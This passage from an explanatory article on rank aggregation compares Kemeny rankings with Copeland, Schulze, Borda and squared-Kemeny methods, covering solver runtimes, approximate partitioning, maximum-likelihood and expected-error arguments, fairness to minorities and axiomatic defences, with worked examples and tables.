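| 121–160 | up to 200 | 1,003 | 131 | 0.17 | 4.8 |
| 161–700 | up to 200 | 905 | 307 | 0.89 | 29 |
| 200–320 | over 200 | 625 | 256 | 1.2 | – |
| 321–1,080 | over 200 | 844 | 356 | 2.7 | – |

The averages leave out four profiles that took the solver more than 300 seconds, each with a block of more than 200 alternatives. Phung and Hamel did not run the baseline on blocks that large because it often exceeded the time limit. More than half of the baseline's time went into writing out the integer program.

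They describe the method as suitable for up to about a thousand alternatives. The average in the last row is 356, so probably few of the profiles were near that size.

A profile's difficulty depends on how much the voters disagree as well as on the number of alternatives. Most profiles in the last row have a fitted Mallows noise level at which an average ballot disagrees with the Kemeny ranking on only about 6% of pairs. In the 45-voter example, the corresponding figure is 42%. Phung and Hamel also simulated 100 profiles, each with 100 alternatives and five nearly random voters, who disagreed with the true ranking on about 39% of pairs. Four of these profiles exceeded the time limit, although they had far fewer alternatives than many of the real profiles that took a second or two.

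Most elections and AI leaderboards have few enough alternatives for an exact solver, so NP-hardness, which Peters proved even for three voters, is a poor guide to whether a particular profile needs a substitute. The case for a substitute is much stronger with many thousands of alternatives. An integer program for 10,000 alternatives has 333 billion constraints on groups of three alternatives, unless data reduction shrinks it. A fast method is also useful if no solver is available or if a program must recompute the ranking constantly.

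"Exact" solvers use rounded decimals, and Phung and Hamel warn that on difficult profiles they often stop at a ranking slightly worse than the optimal one. The tests that settle the order of pairs of candidates avoid this error because they use only whole numbers.

### Solving a large block in pieces

If a block is too large to solve, one can split it anyway and accept some error. Akbari and Escobedo (2023), in *Approximate Condorcet Partitioning*, proposed a way to do this that starts from Copeland scores:

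1. Put alternatives with the same number of wins into one group, and list the groups from most wins to fewest.
2. Join neighbouring groups into pieces, as long as no piece exceeds a chosen size.
3. Find a Kemeny ranking of each piece and place these rankings one after another.

In the 45-voter example, the groups are {E}, {A, B, C} and {D}. With a limit of three, each group is its own piece, and the result is E, A, C, B, D, which scores 193. With a limit of four, E joins A, B and C, and putting those four in their best order gives A, C, E, B, D, which scores 191. The larger piece lowers the score but puts the wrong alternative, A, first. Both results rank C above D because D is in a later piece, whereas the Kemeny ranking puts D above C.

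Phung and Hamel's paper on constrained Kemeny rankings tested the plain version of the method against three refinements that settle pairs before splitting. The first two use the two versions of the pair test. The third is greedy and accepts every pair that passes with equality, so it sometimes rules out all the Kemeny rankings.

Each row of the table covers 100 simulated profiles with 50 alternatives and pieces of up to 20 members. Each entry is the number of profiles for which a method found a Kemeny ranking.

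| Voters | Plain | Pairs settled in every Kemeny ranking | Pairs settled in at least one | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 | 40 | 65 | 42 |
| 5 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 35 |
| 10 | 24 | 71 | 82 | 70 |
| 15 | 48 | 79 | 85 | 88 |
| 20 | 66 | 96 | 98 | 90 |

With 20 voters, the plain version found a Kemeny ranking in 66 cases and the refined versions in 90 to 98. The average score gap was only 0.26% for the plain version and between 0.01% and 0.04% for the refined versions. With five voters, no version found a Kemeny ranking in more than 35 cases, and the average gaps were between 1.2% and 1.6%.

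Larger pieces did not always help. A badly placed boundary can do more harm than a smaller piece. With 20 voters, the version that settles pairs in at least one Kemeny ranking succeeded in all 100 cases when the piece limit was 16, but in only 98 when it was 20.

These simulations test the quality of the results, but not whether an approximation is needed. Real profiles with 20 to 80 alternatives took only 0.03 seconds on average to solve exactly. The method would be most useful on blocks of several thousand alternatives, but how well it does there remains uncertain.

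Another option is to improve a fast ranking. Ali and Meila obtained very small score gaps by moving one alternative at a time. Phung and Hamel suggest cutting a Copeland-type ranking into short windows, replacing each with a Kemeny ranking of its members, then shifting the windows by half their length and repeating. Replacing a window changes only the order of pairs inside it, so the score can never rise. With a fixed window length, the time per pass grows linearly with the number of alternatives, and several processors can share the work.

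Phung and Hamel describe this procedure without testing it, and it can stop before it reaches the Kemeny ranking. In the 45-voter example, with windows of three or four alternatives, the procedure changes the Copeland ranking E, A, C, B, D to A, C, E, B, D and then stops because it can make no further improvement. It reaches the Kemeny ranking only with a window that covers all five alternatives.

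## Whether departing from Kemeny is an error

The distances and score gaps so far were calculated with the Kemeny ranking as the right answer. This is fair if the aim is to overrule as few pairwise preferences as possible, because the Kemeny ranking does that by definition. But people usually combine rankings for a further purpose, such as finding out which alternatives are better or reaching a result that all sides can accept, and another ranking may serve some of these purposes better.

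### The most likely true ranking

The statistical argument for Kemeny goes back to Condorcet, who supposed that a correct ranking exists and that voters perceive it with errors. A voter compares every pair of alternatives, orders each pair correctly with probability $p>\tfrac12$, and starts again if the answers form a cycle. This is the Mallows model in another form. A ballot $v$ at Kendall tau distance $K(r,v)$ from the true ranking $r$ has probability

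$$\frac{\varphi^{K(r,v)}}{Z},\qquad \varphi=\frac{1-p}{p}<1,$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and is the same for every $r$. If $n$ voters make their errors independently, the probability of all their ballots is the product

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\varphi^{K(r,v_i)}}{Z}=\frac{\varphi^{\text{score}(r)}}{Z^n}.$$

Since $\varphi$ is below 1, the ranking with the lowest Kemeny score makes the ballots most probable, as Young pointed out in 1988. This holds for every $p$ above one half, so the result doesn't depend on the voters' exact accuracy.

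The argument for Kemeny depends on the kind of error voters make. Suppose instead that a ballot becomes less probable as the sum of squared differences between its positions and the true ones grows, in proportion to $e^{-\lambda\sum_a(r(a)-v(a))^2}$. The most likely true ranking then minimizes the total of these sums over all ballots. Sorting by average position, which is the Borda count, gives that ranking, so Borda has the same kind of justification as Kemeny under a different model of error. Conitzer (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, asked which common methods have such a model, and only some do if voters err independently.

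### Most likely is not least wrong

Even if the Mallows model is correct, the most likely ranking need not be the one with the fewest expected errors. In the 45-voter example, suppose that $p=0.55$, which is close to the best-fitting value, and that all 120 rankings were equally likely before the vote. Each extra point of Kemeny score then multiplies a ranking's probability by $9/11$. Summing over all 120 rankings gives the following results.

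| Ranking | Chance of being the true ranking | Expected number of wrong pairs, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| E, B, A, D, C (Kemeny) | 15% | 3.1 |
| A, C, E, B, D (second-lowest score) | 13% | 2.9 |
| E, A, C, B, D (Schulze; Copeland with ties by smallest loss) | 8% | 2.4 |
| E, A, B, C, D (Borda) | 0.6% | 2.7 |

The Kemeny ranking is the most likely to be entirely correct, but it is probably wrong, and when it is wrong it tends to be further from the truth than the others. It puts C last, whereas many of the next most likely rankings put C near the top. The Schulze ranking puts C in the middle, and no other ranking has a lower expected number of wrong pairs. The choice between Kemeny and Schulze here depends on whether one wants the greatest chance of a perfect ranking or the fewest wrong pairs on average.

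De Weerdt, Gerding and Stein (2016), in *Minimising the Rank Aggregation Error*, make this argument in general and give a smaller example. One voter, who makes no mistakes, ranks a above b and leaves out c. The true ranking could be a, b, c; a, c, b; or c, a, b, and Kemeny's rule scores all three equally. But a, c, b is one swap away from each of the other two, so its expected error is 2/3 of a swap, compared with 1 for the others. Copeland's method finds this ranking because c ties with both a and b and so finishes between them.

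De Weerdt and colleagues simulated 5 to 50 voters and six alternatives under a Mallows model with $p=2/3$, in which each voter left out each alternative with probability 0.7. They do not clearly state how many profiles each average covers. Kemeny rankings had about 0.5 more wrong pairs, out of 15, than the ranking with the lowest expected error. Copeland did significantly better than Kemeny and sometimes matched the optimum.

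De Weerdt and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data from PrefLib, where online workers had ordered four pictures by the number of dots in them, so the true ranking was known. They used between 10 and 50 voters and again removed 70% of the alternatives from the ballots.

The missing alternatives limit what these experiments show about complete ballots. A voter includes both members of a given pair only 9% of the time, so with ten voters, an average of 39% of pairs go uncompared. Such a profile usually has many Kemeny rankings, and a solver returns one arbitrarily. Copeland's half points put an alternative with few comparisons near the middle, which is a safe place for it. Copeland's advantage may be much smaller when everyone ranks everything, although the 45-voter example proves that an advantage is still possible.

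Kemeny's defenders can also reply that the ranking with the lowest expected error is harder to use. One reason is that it depends on $p$. If the voters in the 45-voter example were accurate enough, the Kemeny ranking would be likely enough to have the lowest expected error too. Another is that, with incomplete ballots, computing the expected error of even one ranking is #P-hard, as De Weerdt and colleagues proved, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. But they report that their optimal method still did best when they did not know the noise level exactly.

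As a practical repair, they suggest swapping neighbours in a ranking whenever a majority prefers the lower one, and repeating until no such pair remains. This improved most of the methods in their tests. They also state a theorem that each such swap lowers the expected error, but this is not always true. Suppose that three voters rank A, C, B, two rank B, A, C, and two rank C, B, A. B beats A by 4 to 3, yet with $p=2/3$ there is a 70% chance that A is truly above B, because A beats C and C beats B by larger majorities. Swapping A and B in the ranking C, A, B therefore raises the expected error.

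### How many votes each method needs

With enough voters, the choice between these methods matters less. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) studied how many Mallows ballots a method needs to return exactly the true ranking with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and found that no method needs fewer than Kemeny with ties broken at random. This is consistent with de Weerdt and colleagues' finding, because a method can have the best chance of being exactly right and still make larger mistakes when it is wrong.

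Copeland and Schulze need only slightly more in the long run. Both return the majority order whenever it is complete and has no cycle, so they recover the truth as soon as every majority is on the right side. Under the Mallows model, the expected margin on any pair is at least a share $2p-1$ of the voters. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that a given majority is tied or wrong to $e^{-n(2p-1)^2/2}$. Adding this up over all the pairs shows that it is enough to have

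$$n\geq\frac{2}{(2p-1)^2}\,\ln\frac{m(m-1)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

For $p=0.6$ and 95% reliability, this gives about 340 voters for 10 alternatives and 575 for 100. The required number grows only with the logarithm of $m$, and Caragiannis and colleagues proved that no method can improve on that rate.

| Method | Votes needed as the number of alternatives grows |
|---|---|
| Kemeny, Copeland, Schulze | proportional to $\ln(m/\varepsilon)$ |
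| Borda | at most proportional to $m^2\ln(m/\varepsilon)$ |
| Plurality, which counts only first places | at least proportional to $(1/\varphi)^m$ |

Plurality does so badly because weak alternatives almost never come first on a ballot. With 50 alternatives and $p=0.6$, it needs at least 35 million votes to order the last two reliably. The figure for Borda is an upper bound and may be far too high, because the proof allows for ballots that move an alternative from one end of the ranking to the other, which are extremely rare in the Mallows model when there are many alternatives.

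Borda is more vulnerable when the errors follow another pattern. Caragiannis and colleagues give this profile of 11 voters:

- four voters: a, b, c
- two voters: b, a, c
- three voters: b, c, a
- two voters: c, a, b

The majority order is a, b, c, since a beats both of the others by 6 to 5 and b beats c by 9 to 2. But b has more first places than a and more places in the top two, so Borda and every other scoring rule that values each place above the next return b, a, c. If a large electorate voted in these proportions, Kemeny, Copeland and Schulze would still return a, b, c and Borda would still return b, a, c, so at least one of the two rankings would be wrong however many people voted.

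This cannot happen if ballots closer to the truth in Kendall tau distance are always more common than those further away. All four methods then eventually find the true ranking, even if the probabilities do not follow the Mallows formula. The 11-voter profile violates this condition whichever of the two rankings is true. If a, b, c is true, for example, the ballot b, c, a has two wrong pairs but is more common than b, a, c, which has one.

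Caragiannis and colleagues stress that real errors can take unpredictable forms, so a method designed for one model of error may be a poor choice in practice. They later found that, within a large family of methods, only one recovers the true ranking as the number of voters grows, for every distance on which the errors might depend. That method returns the most common ballot, so it is of little use with 20 alternatives, where every voter may cast a different ballot. A guarantee about infinitely many voters is therefore not enough to justify choosing a method for a few dozen voters.

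### Kemeny as a stand-in for the truth

Some researchers treat a fast method's distance from Kemeny as a measure of its accuracy. Boehmer and colleagues compared three ways of building a ranking from scores: sorting by score once, picking winners one at a time from the top down, and removing losers one at a time from the bottom up, as Baldwin's method does with Borda scores. They conclude that picking winners one at a time is the best way to detect the "true" ranking.

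The paper's evidence for this comes mainly from plurality scores. When ballots disagreed with the true ranking on a quarter of the pairs, repeatedly picking and removing the plurality winner gave a ranking that differed from Kemeny's on an average of only 0.18 of the 45 pairs. The other two plurality methods differed from it much more. At low noise levels, most candidates had no first places, so a random tie-break decided much of the order. Removing the winners lets weaker candidates collect first places.

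All three ways of using Borda scores came about equally close to Kemeny. In the full version of the study, Boehmer and colleagues repeated the test with voters and candidates at random points in a space, where each voter prefers nearer candidates. When the space was a line, the average normalised distance from Kemeny was 0.27 for picking plurality winners one at a time and 0.43 for the other two plurality methods, not far from the 0.5 of a random ranking. The Borda methods stayed close to Kemeny in every version of the space, and their distance from it, as a share of all pairs, fell as the number of candidates grew.

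The tests measure each method's distance from the Kemeny ranking, even though the Mallows profiles came from a known true ranking, so they measure accuracy only indirectly. This is reasonable when 100 voters make few mistakes, because Kemeny then almost always recovers the true ranking. It is misleading when the ballots are very noisy. If they are completely random, there is no true ranking to find, so Borda's distance of 0.1 from Kemeny is not a meaningful error. Between these extremes, a method could be closer to the true ranking than Kemeny is and still do badly in the comparison.

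### Large minorities

In many uses there is no true ranking, only people or criteria that disagree. Kemeny can then ignore a large minority, because it returns any ranking that more than half the ballots share, whatever the other ballots contain. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* argues that this is often undesirable and studies the other rule Kemeny proposed in 1959, which minimizes the total squared distance to the ballots.

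Suppose that 60% of voters cast one ranking of five alternatives and 40% cast its exact reverse, ten pairs away. Kemeny returns the first ranking and satisfies the minority on no pair. A ranking that is $x$ pairs from the majority's ballot is $10-x$ pairs from the minority's, so the squared rule minimizes

$$0.6x^2+0.4(10-x)^2,$$

which is smallest at $x=4$. The result agrees with the majority on six pairs and with the minority on four, in proportion to their numbers. With more than two groups the division is less exact, but the paper proves a limit on how far the result can be from any input ranking, and the limit is tighter for rankings with more weight.

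Contucci, Panizzi and colleagues (2014), in *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem*, propose keeping the average distance to the ballots low while also spreading it evenly among voters, as measured by the standard deviation of the distances. If half the voters rank A, B, C, D and half rank D, C, B, A, every ranking disagrees with the ballots on three pairs on average. Six rankings disagree with every voter on exactly three pairs, while each of the two ballots agrees with half the voters on all six pairs and with the other half on none. All 24 rankings tie under Kemeny, and one more voter with either ballot would make that ballot the Kemeny ranking.

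They also tested Copeland and Schulze on 24,921 people's ratings of five jokes. The table converts their distances into numbers of pairs and counts a tie as half a pair.

| Ranking of the jokes | Average distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| E, D, C, B, A (Copeland and Schulze) | 4.31 | 2.06 |
| D, E, B, A, C | 4.37 | 1.83 |
| D and E tied, then A, B and C tied | 4.33 | 1.68 |

The second ranking reduces the standard deviation by 11% and raises the average distance by 1.4%. Contucci and colleagues treat rankings with such similar averages as equally good within the noise. That seems too strong here. The first two averages differ by 0.06 pairs, and with so many voters the standard error of that difference is at most 0.02, so the increase is small but probably real.

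They present this as a weakness of Copeland and Schulze, but Kemeny almost certainly shares it. Copeland's ranking has no ties, and a tied pairwise contest is very unlikely with nearly 25,000 voters. If no contest is tied, Copeland's ranking is the majority order, which is also the Kemeny ranking if that ranking may not contain ties.

When there are cycles, a fast method can be fairer than Kemeny. These are the results for the 45-voter example.

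| Method | Ranking | Average distance | Standard deviation | Nearest and furthest voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | E, B, A, D, C | 4.22 | 2.51 | 0 and 7 |
| Schulze; Copeland with ties by smallest loss | E, A, C, B, D | 4.29 | 1.45 | 3 and 7 |
| Squared Kemeny | E, C, B, A, D | 4.33 | 1.05 | 3 and 6 |
| Borda | E, A, B, C, D | 4.58 | 1.86 | 2 and 8 |

The Kemeny ranking matches eight voters' ballots exactly, while 24 others disagree with it on six or seven of the ten pairs. The average voter disagrees with the Schulze ranking on only 0.07 more pairs, and the disagreement is spread much more evenly. The more even spread is partly luck, because neither Schulze nor Copeland is designed to produce it. Someone who wants an even spread should use the squared rule or compare the standard deviations directly.

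### The case for following majorities

Kemeny's defenders can answer that a ranking should follow majorities wherever it can. Almost everyone accepts majority rule when there are only two alternatives, and Contucci and colleagues themselves call it the only rule compatible with democratic principles in that case. Kemeny extends majority rule as far as cycles allow, because no Kemeny ranking places an alternative directly above one that beats it. In the 45-voter example, the squared rule puts E directly above C although C beats E by 24 to 21. Swapping the two would move the ranking closer to 24 voters' ballots and further from the other 21 without changing the order of any other pair, so the 24 could reasonably ask why the minority should prevail.

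Reinforcement provides a second argument for Kemeny. If two regions separately arrive at the same ranking, it would be hard to justify a different national result to either of them. By Young and Levenglick's theorem, every other neutral method violates either reinforcement or the Condorcet condition. The squared rule satisfies reinforcement because its totals add across groups, so it violates the Condorcet condition. The method that minimizes expected error must also violate at least one of the two. Unlike the statistical argument, this one doesn't assume a true ranking or a model of how voters err.

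Local independence is also useful, for example when an employer ranks applicants and the first one declines. A Kemeny ranking of the rest can keep the same order, whereas the other methods may reorder them. Boehmer and colleagues recount Young's proof that only Kemeny's rule combines local independence with reinforcement, unanimity and equal treatment of voters and alternatives.

The axiomatic arguments for Kemeny are much stronger for an election than for estimating the quality of 20 products from a single set of reviews. Perhaps nobody will ever combine those reviews with another set or remove a product, and a user who wants few pairs ranked in the wrong order has no special reason to protect majorities. The axioms are also reasons to accept a large minority's dissatisfaction, but they don't reduce it.

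### Choosing a method by its consistency

A proposal from August 2025 leaves the choice of method to the data. Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, start from a list of acceptable methods and proceed as follows:

1. Split the voters at random into two groups.
2. Apply each method to both groups and measure the Kendall tau distance between its two rankings, with half a point for each pair tied in at least one of them.
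3. Choose the method with the smallest average distance over all possible splits.

Splitting the voters in half and comparing the two rankings resembles an experiment in peer review. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two panels judge the same papers, and the panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted ones. Many people took this as a sign that acceptance depended too much on which reviewers a paper happened to get. A method that returns similar rankings from both halves depends less on which voters happen to be included.

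Berker and colleagues prove that maximizing consistency is computationally hard, so their program samples a limited number of splits. On ballots simulated from known models, it selected the method that returns the most likely true ranking when possible. This result supports using Kemeny if the errors follow the Mallows model and another method if they do not.

A consistent method can still be inaccurate. A method that always listed the alternatives alphabetically would be perfectly consistent, so Berker and colleagues restrict the list to methods that treat all alternatives and voters alike. Such a method can still make the same mistake on both halves. In a very large electorate that voted in the proportions of the 11-voter profile, Kemeny would return a, b, c from almost every half and Borda would return b, a, c. Both would be almost perfectly consistent, so the test would give no useful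 reason to prefer either.
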